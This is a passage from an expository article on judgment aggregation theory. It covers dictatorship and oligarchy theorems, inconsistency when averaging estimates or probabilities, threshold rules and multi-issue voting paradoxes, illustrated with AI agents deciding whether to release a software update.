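4. Let A be the agent who wins alone. Since B does not, A and C together win, by step 1. Since C does not, A and B together win. B and C together lose, because A wins alone. Every coalition that includes A therefore wins and every coalition without A loses, so the group always adopts A's judgments.

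Dietrich and List (2005), in *Arrow's theorem in judgment aggregation*, gave a similar proof for groups of any size and a much wider class of agendas. They also showed that dropping the assumption about unanimous members allows only one more kind of rule, the *inverse dictatorship*, in which the group always adopts the opposite of one fixed member's judgments. Even this rule fails on the company's agenda. If the inverse dictator judged the update secure but unlawful, and so wanted to hold it back, the group would judge it insecure but lawful and still release it.

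Dietrich and List's theorem requires the agenda to have two properties. First, it must be non-simple, meaning that it has a minimal inconsistent set with at least three members. Second, it must be *even-number negatable*, meaning that it has a minimal inconsistent set that can be made consistent by negating an even number of its members. The company's agenda has both properties because it contains the set {p, q, ¬(p ∧ q)}. Negating p and q gives {¬p, ¬q, ¬(p ∧ q)}, which describes an update that fails both conditions and is not deployed.

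The agenda consisting of p, q and "p if and only if q", with their negations, fails the second requirement. The agents might judge whether the update is lawful at home (p), whether it is lawful abroad (q), and whether the answer is the same in both places. Majority judgments can contradict each other here too, but with an odd number of agents, the judgments produced by the *parity rule* never do. This rule accepts a proposition if and only if an odd number of agents accept it, and it treats all agents and all propositions alike. It is also absurd, because if only one of three agents thinks the update is lawful at home, the group accepts that it is, but if a second agent comes to agree, the group rejects it.

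A fifth condition, *monotonicity*, excludes the parity rule. It requires that when a group accepts a proposition, more support for that proposition never leads the group to reject it. In *Abstract Arrowian Aggregation*, Nehring and Puppe (2010) find it hard to see how a rule that violates monotonicity could be of practical interest, at least when the rule decides each proposition separately.

### Agendas that force a dictatorship

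Neutrality is also open to challenge. A careful company may well want stronger support for "secure" than for "insecure", or a higher standard for security than for a minor requirement. Suppose we drop neutrality, keep independence, and require *unanimity preservation*, meaning that the group adopts any judgment set that all its members hold. Whether any acceptable rule remains then depends on how tightly the propositions on the agenda are connected.

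Nehring and Puppe measure this with *conditional entailment*. A proposition φ conditionally entails ψ if φ and some other propositions Y on the agenda together entail ψ, where Y is consistent with each of φ and ¬ψ. For instance, "secure" conditionally entails "release" because "secure" and "lawful" together entail "release". An agenda is *totally blocked* if a chain of conditional entailments leads from every proposition on it to every other.

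The chains matter because a coalition that wins on one proposition in a chain also wins on the next. Suppose a coalition wins on "secure". Let every agent accept "lawful", and let only the coalition's members accept "secure" and therefore "release". The group accepts "lawful" because everyone does, and "secure" because the coalition wins on it, so it has to accept "release" as well. The coalition therefore also wins on "release". On a totally blocked agenda, a coalition that wins on one proposition wins on all of them. Neutrality then follows from the other conditions, and the argument that there must be a dictator applies again.

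The company's three-question agenda is not totally blocked. From "secure" one can reach "insecure" in three steps:

- "secure" entails "unlawful", given "hold back"
- "unlawful" entails "hold back"
- "hold back" entails "insecure", given "lawful".

But Dokow and Holzman (2010) showed in *Aggregation of binary evaluations* that, for agendas of this form, no step leads from a negative answer to a positive one. Any coalition that can get the group to accept "secure" can therefore also get it to accept "insecure", but the reverse need not hold.

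This leaves room for rules that make "yes" harder to reach than "no". Dokow and Holzman state that every surviving rule fixes a set of agents and has the group answer "yes" to a question if and only if every agent in that set does. Such a rule is an *oligarchy*, and a dictatorship is an oligarchy of one. If all agents count equally, the set must include everyone, so each agent can veto any "yes".

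This rule is always consistent, but it can contradict the majority. On the profile of A, B and C, the group would record the update as insecure and unlawful, although two of the three agents called it secure and two called it lawful. The rule would also block most good updates. Suppose again that an update meets both conditions and that each agent judges each condition correctly 80% of the time, independently. All three agents then recommend release only 26% of the time, while a majority recommends it 70% of the time. With eleven agents, all of them recommend release less than 1% of the time.

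Even the veto rule no longer guarantees consistent answers if the company adds one more question. Suppose the company also asks whether to keep the update for further work or scrap it, and its policy is to keep any update that is secure or lawful (p ∨ q). A and B judge the update secure but unlawful, and C judges it lawful but insecure. All three want to keep it, so the group must too. But they are not unanimous on security or on lawfulness, so the veto rule answers "no" to both, and under the policy those answers mean that the company should scrap the update.

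With the new question added, "insecure" entails "lawful" given "keep", so a chain can now run from negative answers to positive ones. Dokow and Holzman proved that this four-question agenda is totally blocked and that every rule for it with universal domain, collective rationality, independence and unanimity preservation is a dictatorship. They also observed that three questions are never enough for this result if two can be answered freely and their answers settle the third. They suggest this may explain why List and Pettit assumed systematicity to get a theorem from the court's example.

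The table gives the general results. Each row assumes universal domain and collective rationality and lists the other conditions the rule must satisfy. With three or more agents, only dictatorships satisfy these conditions on the agendas in the second column, and on any other agenda some non-dictatorial rule does too.

| Further conditions on the rule | Agendas that leave only dictatorships | Source |
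|---|---|---|
| Systematicity and unanimity preservation | Not simple, and even-number negatable | Dietrich and List |
| Systematicity and monotonicity | Not simple | Nehring and Puppe |
| Independence and unanimity preservation | Totally blocked, and even-number negatable | Dokow and Holzman |
| Independence, unanimity preservation and monotonicity | Totally blocked | Nehring and Puppe |

Nehring and Puppe point out that a rule can avoid dictatorship and still give one agent almost all the power, or put different agents in sole charge of different questions. Dietrich and List (2013), in *Propositionwise judgment aggregation*, also consider avoiding dictatorship too weak a requirement to make a procedure democratic, and ask when a rule can also avoid oligarchy, give nobody a veto, or treat all members alike. Independent rules that preserve unanimity and treat all members alike exist for groups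 of every size if and only if the agenda has no proposition φ with chains running both from φ to ¬φ and from ¬φ to φ. The company's three-question agenda meets this condition, but the only monotonic rule of this kind that it allows is the veto rule.

Researchers are still extending these results. *Aggregation of evaluations without unanimity* (Filmus, 2025) works out which independent rules are possible if the group need not follow its members even when they all agree. Filmus has also formalized the main results in the proof checker Lean. *Arrow-Type Impossibility for Genuinely Modal Judgments* (2026) proves a dictatorship theorem for judgments about what is possible or necessary, such as a security reviewer's judgment about whether an attacker could get in.

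### Condorcet's cycle and Arrow's theorem

These theorems resemble a much older result about preferences, Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem of 1951. One can turn a ranking into a judgment set by treating "x is better than y" as a proposition that an agent accepts or rejects. Suppose the hospital's three agents rank three scanners, x, y and z. The first agent's order is x, y, z, the second's is z, x, y, and the third's is y, z, x. Their judgments are:

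| | x better than y? | y better than z? | x better than z? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Agent 2 | yes | no | no |
| Agent 3 | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

This is Condorcet's cycle, and the answers follow the same pattern as those of A, B and C. Transitivity corresponds to the company's release rule. It requires an agent who ranks x above y, and y above z, to also rank x above z. Each agent meets this requirement, but the majority judgments violate it.

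Arrow's theorem concerns rules that combine members' rankings of three or more options into a group ranking. Arrow proved that such a rule must be a dictatorship if it works for every combination of rankings, places x above y whenever all members do, and ranks x against y based only on how members rank those two. When the theorem is translated into judgment aggregation, these three conditions become universal domain, unanimity preservation and independence, and the requirement that the group's ranking be proper becomes collective rationality.

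To derive Arrow's theorem from the newer ones, one only has to check the agenda. It is even-number negatable, because the cycle "x beats y, y beats z, z beats x" becomes an ordinary ranking (z, y, x) if one reverses its first two claims. It is also totally blocked. Dietrich and List give the chains, one of which leads from "x beats y" to its own denial:

- "x beats y" entails "x beats z", given "y beats z"
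- "x beats z" entails "y beats z", given "y beats x"
- "y beats z" entails "y beats x", given "z beats x".

Dokow and Holzman derived Arrow's theorem in the same way. Both derivations cover only rankings without ties. Arrow's original theorem also allows members to be indifferent between options, a case Dokow and Holzman covered in a further paper.

List and Pettit's 2002 theorem is not enough for this derivation. In a later comparison with Arrow's theorem, they explained that neither theorem is a simple corollary of the other. Theirs makes stronger demands on the aggregation rule, since systematicity implies independence and anonymity excludes more than dictatorships. But unlike Arrow's, it doesn't require the group to follow its members when they are unanimous.

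Translating in the other direction would treat judgment aggregation as a special case of voting on options, where each option is a whole judgment set such as "secure, unlawful, hold back". But List and Pettit point out that an agent's judgments reveal only its first choice among these sets. We know that A prefers its own set, but not whether A would rather see the group adopt B's or C's.

The missing information can decide the outcome. In one of List and Pettit's examples, the members' judgments conflict like those of the three judges, but one package still beats each of the others in a majority vote based on the members' full rankings. In a second example, majority votes between packages form a cycle even though the majority judgments are consistent. A developer could ask agents to rank whole packages, but that would be a different procedure that requires more information from each agent.

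Judgments that don't involve ranking can have the same structure as a ranking. In *Judgment aggregation*, List and Puppe (2007) discuss a problem from Kasher and Rubinstein in which group members judge which of them belong to a category, knowing that at least one does and at least one does not. Suppose three agents know from the logs that one or two of them leaked a file, and each suspects a different one. Majority voting clears all three, even though they all agree that at least one of them did it.

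The three questions about guilt have eight possible combinations of answers, and the logs rule out "all guilty" and "none guilty". Ranking three options x, y and z also involves three yes-or-no questions: whether x beats y, y beats z and z beats x. The answers cannot be all "yes" or all "no", because either would be a cycle, and the other six combinations are the six possible rankings. The two problems therefore have the same structure. If the agents decide each question of guilt separately and respect unanimity, only a dictatorship guarantees a set of culprits consistent with the logs.

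### What the theorems leave open

One profile on which a rule fails is enough to prove that the rule violates the conditions, so the theorems don't establish how often it will fail in a real group. With three agents, majority voting produces contradictory judgments on only 6 of the 64 profiles, and some groups may never produce any of those 6.

For example, suppose three agents differ only in how strict they are. The most lenient finds the update secure and lawful, the next finds it secure but unlawful, and the strictest finds it neither. On every question, the agents who say "yes" are more lenient than those who say "no". The middle agent is therefore always in the majority, so the group's judgments match that agent's. List and Pettit describe this pattern for any odd number of members. A developer who knew that the agents' answers would always follow this pattern could safely use majority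 voting. The theorems rule out a guarantee that holds whatever the agents answer.

Alignment does not guarantee that a group's collective judgments will be consistent. The theorems already assume that each member's judgments are consistent and complete, and the proofs do not depend on whether the members are loyal or well informed. Alignment would help only if it prevented the profiles (combinations of individual judgments) that lead to inconsistency, as it does when the agents share the same evidence and that evidence supports a single answer. List and Pettit note that the theorem still holds if a rule must also accept inconsistent or incomplete judgment sets, because the rule must still handle every profile of consistent and complete ones.

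The theorems also apply only to functions that take the members' answers as their sole input. They do not cover an agent that reads the others' evidence and reasons before it writes a summary, or procedures that involve chance. For example, a group could draw one agent at random for each case and adopt that agent's whole judgment set. The result would always be consistent, and every agent would have the same chance of being drawn, but a single agent would decide each case.

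Much of the debate about what the theorems mean in practice concerns independence. Nehring and Puppe give several reasons for wanting it. The group needs to collect only the votes on the question at hand, its verdict does not depend on the order in which questions come up, and adding a question does not change the answers to old ones. These advantages matter to a company whose agents add to a shared record over many months.

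However, List and Puppe report Chapman and Mongin's objection that independence ignores the connections between propositions, which are the whole source of the problem. The objection has force in the company's case because B's only reason for holding back the update is that B thinks it is unlawful. It therefore seems odd to insist that the votes on lawfulness must not influence the group's decision about release.

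Dietrich and List see the main value of their theorems as "indicating what conditions must be relaxed" if a group is to reach consistent judgments. A premise-based procedure relaxes independence and a supermajority rule relaxes completeness, so the theorems are no argument against either.

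## Inconsistency when agents report numbers or probabilities

A yes-or-no vote discards each agent's degree of confidence, so an agent that barely believes an update is secure counts as much as one that is certain. Many AI systems therefore collect scores, estimates or probabilities from agents and combine them by taking the average or median. An average reflects every agent's number, including those of a minority, but whether it avoids the contradictions of majority voting depends on the formula that connects the quantities.

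### Three estimates of GDP

In *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, Dietrich and List imagine three experts who estimate a country's productivity (GDP per worker), its employment and its GDP for some future year. All three accept that GDP equals productivity times employment.

| | Productivity (euros per worker) | Employment (workers) | GDP (euros) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 116,000 | 25 million | 2,900 billion |
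| Expert 2 | 87,000 | 39 million | 3,393 billion |
| Expert 3 | 106,000 | 26 million | 2,756 billion |
| Median | 106,000 | 26 million | 2,900 billion |
| Average | 103,000 | 30 million | 3,016 billion |

Each expert's GDP estimate is the product of their productivity and employment estimates. But multiplying the median productivity and employment estimates gives a GDP of 2,756 billion, while the median GDP estimate is 2,900 billion. Multiplying the averages gives 3,090 billion, while the average GDP estimate is 3,016 billion.

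The medians are inconsistent for much the same reason that majority votes can be. With an odd number of experts, the median is the only value that one majority considers not too high and another considers not too low. Expert 3 is in the middle on productivity and employment but has the lowest estimate of GDP. The majorities behind the three medians therefore consist of different people.

The averages are inconsistent because the average of a product generally differs from the product of the averages. The difference is the covariance, which measures whether experts who give a high figure for one quantity also tend to give a high figure for the other. Here the expert with the lowest productivity estimate has by far the highest employment estimate, so the covariance is negative, at about −74 billion, which accounts for the whole gap between 3,016 and 3,090.

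### Which formulas are safe

Claussen and Røisland (2005) proved in *Collective economic decisions and the discursive dilemma* that averages always satisfy the formula if it is linear, meaning that the conclusion is a weighted sum of the premises, perhaps plus a constant. For any other formula, there is some set of estimates whose averages don't satisfy it.

Many scoring systems are linear. If several agents grade an essay on accuracy and style, and each agent's total is the sum of its two marks, the average total equals the sum of the average marks.

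Medians can be inconsistent with each other even when each agent's numbers are consistent. In one of Claussen and Røisland's examples, the members' judgments on two quantities are (2, 3), (4, 1) and (1, 2). If these are three agents' marks for accuracy and style, their totals are 5, 5 and 3. The median marks are 2 and 2, which add up to 4, but the median total is 5. Claussen and Røisland proved that medians can conflict in this way whenever the conclusion (here, the total) depends on two or more premises (here, the marks).

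For a pure product such as GDP, the group can instead use the geometric mean, which is the n-th root of the product of n positive numbers. The geometric mean of a product always equals the product of the geometric means, so both calculations in the GDP example give about 3,004 billion. But geometric means do not preserve sums, so this method would fail if the experts also had to estimate GDP as the sum of consumption, investment and other spending. Neither kind of mean is reliable when the quantities are connected by both sums and products.

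### An impossibility theorem for numbers

Dietrich and List's Theorem 1 extends the yes-or-no impossibility results to variables with many possible values. An *evaluation* assigns a value to every variable, and it is consistent if it respects the connections between them. The theorem concerns six conditions on an aggregation rule. Four carry over from the yes-or-no theorems: *universality* (another name for universal domain), *collective rationality*, *anonymity* and *issuewise independence*. The other two are:

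- *Pairwise neutrality*: suppose the group splits into two camps, each behind one evaluation, and the first camp's evaluation wins. If the camps swap evaluations, the first camp must still win.

- *Reinforcement monotonicity*: if a member switches to the group's evaluation, the group's evaluation does not change.

As before, a problem is *non-simple* if it has a minimal inconsistent set with at least three members. The members are now values of different variables. The median estimates of productivity, employment and GDP form such a set because they can't all be true together, but any two of them could be. Theorem 1 states that no aggregation rule for a non-simple problem satisfies all six conditions.

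The table shows which conditions the common rules violate in general. A distance-based rule chooses the consistent evaluation with the smallest total distance from the members' evaluations.

| Rule | Conditions it violates |
|---|---|
| Median of each variable | Collective rationality |
| Average of each variable | Collective rationality, reinforcement monotonicity |
| Distance-based rule | Issuewise independence |
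| Dictatorship | Anonymity |

Averaging violates reinforcement monotonicity. For example, if one agent estimates 10 and another 20, the average is 15. If the first agent then adopts the group's estimate of 15, the average moves to 17.5.

This violation may seem minor, because averaging satisfies the other five conditions when the formula is linear, and Dietrich and List concede that the violated condition is open to challenge. They also question issuewise independence, much as Chapman and Mongin did. They want both conditions mainly because, without them, members can sometimes steer the result by misreporting their estimates.

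### Averaging risk scores

Suppose two agents assess the risk of releasing an update. Each estimates the likelihood and severity of an incident and multiplies the two. Company policy requires a human reviewer if the risk exceeds 1.5.

| | Likelihood | Severity | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 0.1 | 10 | 1 |
| Agent 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
| Average | 0.3 | 6 | 1 |

The agents agree that the risk is 1. But a program that averages each component across the agents and then multiplies the averages gets 0.3 × 6 = 1.8 and calls in the reviewer, although neither agent thinks the risk reaches the threshold.

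Averaging the components can also understate the average risk. If agent 1 had reported 0.1 and 2, and agent 2 had reported 0.5 and 10, their risks would be 0.2 and 5, with an average of 2.6. The component averages would be the same as before and would still multiply to 1.8. Averaging the components therefore overstates the average risk when the agents who expect more frequent incidents expect milder ones, and understates it when they expect more severe ones.

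In the original case, 1 may still be the wrong answer. If agent 1 has better evidence on likelihood and agent 2 has better evidence on severity, the best estimate may be 0.1 × 2 = 0.2. If the reverse is true, it may be 0.5 × 10 = 5. The agents may also have different incidents in mind, such as a rare data breach and a common but brief outage. In that case, the averages describe an incident that neither agent expects, and the company should ask for an estimate of each incident.

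The meaning of the severity scale matters too. Dietrich and List point out that averages make sense only if the scale is not arbitrary. Averaging temperatures works equally well in Celsius and Fahrenheit, but averaging estimates of an earthquake's severity gives different results on a linear and a logarithmic scale. If severity scores only rank outcomes from mild to catastrophic, their average has no clear meaning. A median requires only a ranking, but multiplying a score by a likelihood requires more than that.

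### Pooling probabilities

Probabilities look more promising because their basic laws are linear. An agent's probabilities are *coherent* if they obey these laws: no probability is negative, a certainty has probability 1, and the probability that one of two mutually exclusive events happens is the sum of their probabilities.

*Linear pooling* takes a weighted average of the agents' probabilities for each event A:

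P(A) = w₁P₁(A) + … + wₙPₙ(A),

where the weights w₁, …, wₙ are not negative and add up to 1. If every agent is coherent, so is the pool. For mutually exclusive events A and B, each agent's probability for "A or B" is the sum of its probabilities for A and for B, and averaging preserves sums.

*Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* (Dietrich and List, 2014) presents a theorem by Aczél and Wagner and by McConway for agendas that contain every event one can form from three or more possible states of the world. On these agendas, linear pooling is the only method that decides each event independently, preserves unanimity and always gives coherent results. This is an advantage over yes-or-no voting, where requiring independence often leaves only dictatorships. However, each agent's weight must be the same for every event, so a company cannot give its security specialist more weight on security and its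 legal specialist more weight on law without risking incoherent results.

Other popular methods lack this guarantee. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) tests several ways to combine language models' probabilities, including the median and the log-odds mean, which averages the logarithms of the odds and converts the result back into a probability. Suppose three agents know that exactly one of three components caused a failure. Each agent assigns 0.8 to a different component and 0.1 to each of the other two. The median for every component is 0.1, so the group's probabilities add up to 0.3. The log-odds mean gives each component about 0.27, for a total of 0.81. The ordinary average gives each component one third, for a total of 1.

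Accuracy tests may not reveal this difference. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) reports a Brier score of 0.1140 for the average of ten AI forecasts and 0.1138 for the median. (The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, coded as 1 or 0, so lower is better.) Both were much better than a single forecast, but the test scores each question separately and does not measure whether the answers to related questions are consistent.

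Existing AI forecasters are not coherent even before their forecasts are pooled. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, asked a forecaster built on GPT-5.1 about groups of related events, such as a candidate winning by at least 1% and by at least 5%. Its probabilities often broke the laws of probability. Averaging ten runs improved the Brier score by 6.6% and reduced the two kinds of violation they compared by 42% and 53%. The guarantee for linear pooling assumes that each agent is coherent, so incoherence in a real system's pooled forecasts may come from the individual forecasts rather than the pooling.

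### Losing an agreed independence

Linear pooling can still fail to preserve independence between propositions, even when all the agents agree on it. Two propositions p and q are probabilistically independent if P(p ∧ q) = P(p) × P(q), so that learning one does not change the probability of the other. Each agent's probabilities can satisfy this equation while their averages do not, because the average of several products need not equal the product of the averages.

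| | Secure (p) | Lawful (q) | Both (p ∧ q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| Agent 2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.41 |

Both agents treat security and lawfulness as independent. If the group also did, its probability for both would be 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, but the pooled probability is 0.41. For two agents with equal weights, the gap is one quarter of the product of their differences on p and q, here ¼ × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.16. It disappears only if the agents agree about p or agree about q.

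The pool is coherent, but it treats security as strong evidence of lawfulness. If the group learned that the update is secure, it would raise its probability that the update is lawful from 0.5 to 0.41/0.5 = 0.82. Suppose one program uses the pooled 0.41, while another multiplies the two pooled probabilities because every agent says security and lawfulness are independent. The programs will then act on different probabilities that the update is both secure and lawful, 0.41 and 0.25. Elkin and Pettigrew, in *Opinion Pooling*, report an argument by Kyburg and Pittarelli that when pooling fails to preserve an independence all members agree on, the group can accept a set of bets that is certain to lose money.

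There is also a case for the pooled answer. *Opinion Pooling* includes a theorem by Raiffa that when a linear pool is updated on a new fact, each agent's weight changes in proportion to the probability it had given that fact. If the update is found to be secure, agent 1's weight rises from 0.5 to 0.9, and the new pooled probability is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. The group has learned that agent 1 was closer to the truth about security, but nothing about the law. Whether it should therefore trust agent 1 more on the law depends on whether the same skill or evidence lies behind both judgments.

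Dietrich and List also doubt that a group should preserve every independence. They think it more plausible to preserve those that reflect how the world works, such as the absence of any causal link, than those that are accidental features of the agents' numbers. Geometric pooling preserves the independence in the example. It takes a geometric mean of the agents' probabilities for each complete possibility and rescales the results to add up to 1, which gives 0.5, 0.5 and 0.25. But Genest and Wagner proved that no linear, geometric or multiplicative method except a dictatorship preserves independence on every agenda.

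### From probabilities back to verdicts

A company must either release an update or not, so it has to turn probabilities into a decision, usually by setting a threshold. Suppose the group accepts any proposition with a pooled probability above one half.

If agents A, B and C from the earlier release decision are certain of their answers, their probabilities are all 1 or 0. The average probability of a proposition is then the share of agents who accept it, so majority voting is a special case of linear pooling with a threshold. The averages are two thirds for "secure", two thirds for "lawful" and one third for "release". These probabilities are coherent, but applying the threshold to them gives "secure", "lawful" and "do not release", the same contradiction as before.

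The threshold can produce the same contradiction even when the agents agree. If every agent gives "secure" and "lawful" a probability of 0.65 each and treats them as independent, the probability of both is 0.42. A single agent that applied the threshold to its own probabilities would contradict itself too. The lottery paradox is an extreme version of this problem. In a fair lottery with a thousand tickets and one winner, each ticket has a 99.9% chance of losing, so anyone using a 99% threshold would believe that each ticket will lose.

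A high enough threshold prevents contradictions on a given agenda. In a minimal inconsistent set of m propositions, at least one must be false, so their probabilities add up to at most m − 1 and cannot all exceed (m − 1)/m. For the company's release rule, m is 3, so the safe threshold is two thirds. For a ten-item checklist, the set contains the ten items and the denial that all of them hold, so the safe threshold is 10/11, or about 91%.

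The drawback is that the group leaves some questions open. Suppose the threshold is 0.7 and the pooled probabilities are 0.8 for "secure", 0.8 for "lawful" and 0.64 for both. The group accepts that the update is secure and that it is lawful, but reaches no verdict on release, even though its own rule is to release any update that is both.

More elaborate methods face the same choice. Wang and Kim (2023), in *Aggregating Credences into Beliefs*, study rules that turn the members' probabilities for a proposition into a group verdict on that proposition. They assume that the rule works for all coherent probabilities and accepts whatever all members consider certain. On many agendas, no such rule is always both complete and consistent. The company's agenda is one of these once it adds the question of whether to keep the update for further work. Even a dictatorship fails, because one agent's probabilities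 can produce contradictory verdicts.

Wang and Kim also considered rules that let the group leave questions open but require it to accept everything that follows from what it has accepted. Even on the company's original three-question agenda, only one such rule treats all members alike, applies the same standard to every proposition and never accepts what all members consider impossible. It accepts a proposition only when every member gives it a probability of exactly 1. Agents that always allow for some chance of error would therefore never reach a verdict on any of the three questions.

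## Collective decisions that no member endorses

A group can avoid contradiction and still make a decision that every member opposes. Suppose the software company adds a third check. It now releases an update if and only if the update is secure (p), lawful (q) and compatible with customers' existing systems (r). Each of the three agents thinks the update fails a different check.

| | Secure (p)? | Lawful (q)? | Compatible (r)? | Release (p ∧ q ∧ r)? |
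|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | no | yes | yes | no |
| Agent B | yes | no | yes | no |
| Agent C | yes | yes | no | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | yes | no |

All three agents would hold the update back. But each check passes by two votes to one, so if the company follows the premise-based procedure, it releases the update. The group's judgment set is {p, q, r, p ∧ q ∧ r}, which is complete and consistent, so a program that tests only for contradictions would not flag it.

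Pettit (2003), in *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, gives a version of his workplace example that fits this pattern. The employees must also judge whether they can bear the loss of pay. Each answers "yes" to two of the three questions and opposes the sacrifice, but a majority answers "yes" to every question. Nehring (2005), in *The (Im)Possibility of a Paretian Rational*, describes three judges who split in the same way over whether a defendant had a duty of care, was negligent and caused the damage. The title refers to the Pareto principle, which requires a group to choose one option over another if all its members prefer it. Nehring considers this conflict more serious than the ordinary discursive dilemma because a group may have good reasons to overrule a majority of its members, but overruling all of them is much harder to justify.

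Under majority voting, this can't happen when there are two conditions, because any two majorities share a member, who accepts both conditions and so favours release. With three conditions, it happens in only 6 of the 512 possible profiles for three agents. It becomes more common on long checklists. In the earlier case of three agents who are each 90% accurate on a ten-item checklist, it happens about 13% of the time when the update actually meets every item.

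When specialists each decide one condition, two agents and two conditions are enough to produce a decision that neither agent endorses. Suppose a security agent finds an update secure but doubts that it is lawful, while a legal agent finds it lawful but doubts that it is secure. Both would hold the update back, but a program that uses each agent's judgment only on its own specialty will release it. Nehring, who takes this case from Dietrich and List, shows that such a conflict is possible whenever separate sets of experts decide two of the conditions.

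### When any one reason is enough

The opposite failure can occur when a single reason is enough for a "yes". Suppose the company's policy is to take a server offline if there is good evidence of a stolen password, altered system files or a data leak. Agent A is convinced only of the stolen password, B only of the altered files and C only of the leak. All three would take the server offline. But each reason loses two votes to one, so a premise-based procedure leaves the server running.

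In List's *The Discursive Dilemma and Public Reason*, a legislature agrees unanimously to protect a natural habitat. Some members want to protect it for its beauty, others for its rare species, its religious significance or the tourists it attracts. When the legislators try to draft a declaration explaining their decision, a majority rejects each proposed wording.

Different voting thresholds can prevent both failures. For a policy with K necessary conditions, Nehring shows that the group can accept each condition only when more than a fraction 1 − 1/K of its members do. Fewer than 1/K of the members then reject each accepted condition. If all K pass, the members who reject at least one cannot include the whole group, so at least one member accepts them all. With three checks and seven agents, each check would need five votes. If any one of K reasons is enough for the policy, the group should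 instead accept a reason when at least 1/K of its members do. The company would therefore need high thresholds for releasing updates and low ones for taking servers offline.

Suppose the company releases any update that passes at least two of four tests. All three agents think an update passed the first test, and each thinks it passed a different one of the other three. Every agent therefore favours release, but under majority voting the group accepts only the first test and holds the update back. Nehring proved that no choice of voting thresholds rules out such conflicts under this policy, even if the thresholds differ from test to test. Among monotonic rules that decide each test separately and follow the members when they all agree on a test, only dictatorships always respect a unanimous verdict on release. The same holds for any policy with five or more tests in which no single test is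 necessary or sufficient for release, provided that passing an extra test never counts against an update.

Chapman and Mongin's objection to independence is weaker against this theorem because Nehring requires independence only among the tests, which are not logically connected.

### Winning combinations that nobody chose

The agents' votes on the three checks also illustrate the *paradox of multiple elections* (Brams, Kilgour and Zwicker 1998). When people vote on several questions separately, the winning combination of answers can be the one that the fewest voters chose. A voted no-yes-yes, B yes-no-yes and C yes-yes-no. Yes wins each check two to one, so the winning combination is yes-yes-yes, which no agent chose.

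This can happen even when the questions have no logical connection. In an example from Brams and colleagues, three Americans each vote for two Democrats and one Republican for president, senator and representative, with each choosing the Republican for a different office. Democrats win all three offices, although nobody voted for three Democrats. Brams and colleagues also examined about 1.8 million ballots from Los Angeles County in 1990, when voters faced 28 propositions, and found that none matched the winning combination. This is not very surprising, because 28 yes-or-no questions have about 268 million possible combinations of answers. In an example with only two questions, the US House of Representatives passed both a budget and the North American Free Trade Agreement in 1993, although only 18% of its members voted for both.

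Voters may not dislike a combination that none of them voted for. As Brams and colleagues point out, the paradox shows only that the winner is no voter's first choice, at least if everyone votes sincerely. Each of the three Americans got two of the three officials they wanted, and three Democrats may well have been everyone's second choice. The company's agents also each agree with the group on two of the three checks, but the release rule requires all three, so the one disagreement makes each agent oppose the group's decision.

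Voters who care about how the answers fit together can fare much worse. *Strategic Sequential Voting in Multi-Issue* shows that when such voters know each other's preferences and vote strategically on one issue after another, the winning combination can come close to the bottom of every voter's ranking.

### Majorities that lose on most issues

A milder failure occurs when some members fully agree with the outcome but most members disagree with it on most issues. *Condorcet Winners and Anscombe's Paradox Under Weighted Binary Voting* (Baharav, Constantinescu and Wattenhofer, 2025) illustrates this with five voters, here agents, and three unconnected issues.

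| | Issue 1 | Issue 2 | Issue 3 | Agreement with the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | yes | no | no | 1 of 3 |
| Agent 2 | no | yes | no | 1 of 3 |
| Agent 3 | no | no | yes | 1 of 3 |
| Agent 4 | yes | yes | yes | 3 of 3 |
| Agent 5 | yes | yes | yes | 3 of 3 |
| Majority | yes | yes | yes | |

Every issue passes by three votes to two, yet agents 1, 2 and 3, a majority of the group, each disagree with the result on two of the three issues. This is *Anscombe's paradox*, which the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe described in 1976.

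The same table illustrates *Ostrogorski's paradox*. Suppose one party promises "yes" on all three issues, another promises "no" on all three, and each agent votes for the party it agrees with on more issues. The "no" party wins by three votes to two, even though on each issue a majority of the agents prefers "yes". Baharav and colleagues use the name more broadly, for any case in which the package of majority answers would lose a vote against some other package. They proved that checking whether such a rival package exists is computationally hard when there are many issues.

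Anscombe's paradox requires fairly close votes. If more than half the agents disagree with the result on more than half the issues, more than a quarter of all individual votes went against the result. The paradox therefore cannot occur if the winning sides average at least three quarters of the votes, a condition that Baharav and colleagues credit to Wagner. In the table, the winning sides average 60%.

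Both paradoxes also assume that the agents care equally about every issue. If agent 1 cares far more about issue 1 than the other two, it may be content with the result. Baharav and colleagues show that a version of the three-quarters rule still works when agents weight the issues differently, as long as the votes are weighted accordingly.

*Two aggregation paradoxes in social decision making (2006)* compares Ostrogorski's paradox with the discursive dilemma. In the discursive dilemma, the group's answers are logically inconsistent. In Ostrogorski's paradox, the outcome depends on whether one counts votes by issue or by package. Adding a decision rule can turn Ostrogorski's paradox into the discursive dilemma. If the three issues are the company's checks, and the company releases any update that passes at least two, agents 1, 2 and 3 each count one pass and oppose release. For each check,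 a majority judges that the update passes, but a majority also opposes release, which contradicts the company's rule.

### Agreement for incompatible reasons

A, B and C all oppose release, but each for a reason that the other two reject. In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, Mongin (2015) calls it *spurious unanimity* when people agree on what to do but not on why, though his article concerns preferences between options more generally.

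In his main example, a poor country with old traditions must decide whether to build a bridge to a richer, fast-changing neighbour. One group of citizens expects the bridge to bring in so many goods and people that the traditional way of life will disappear, and welcomes this. The other group loves the traditional way of life and expects the bridge to bring only a little extra convenience. Both groups want the bridge, but they disagree about what it will do and what would be good for the country. If one group's forecast is right, the other will regret its choice.

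Mongin shows that two such disagreements can cancel out. Suppose option 1 leads to outcome c if an event E happens and to outcome d if it does not, while option 2 does the reverse. A person who maximises expected utility prefers option 1 if and only if

[P(E) − P(not E)] × [U(c) − U(d)] > 0,

where P is the person's probability and U their utility. Someone who thinks E likely and prefers c gets two positive factors. Someone who thinks E unlikely and prefers d gets two negative factors, whose product is also positive. Both choose option 1, although they disagree about everything that matters to the choice.

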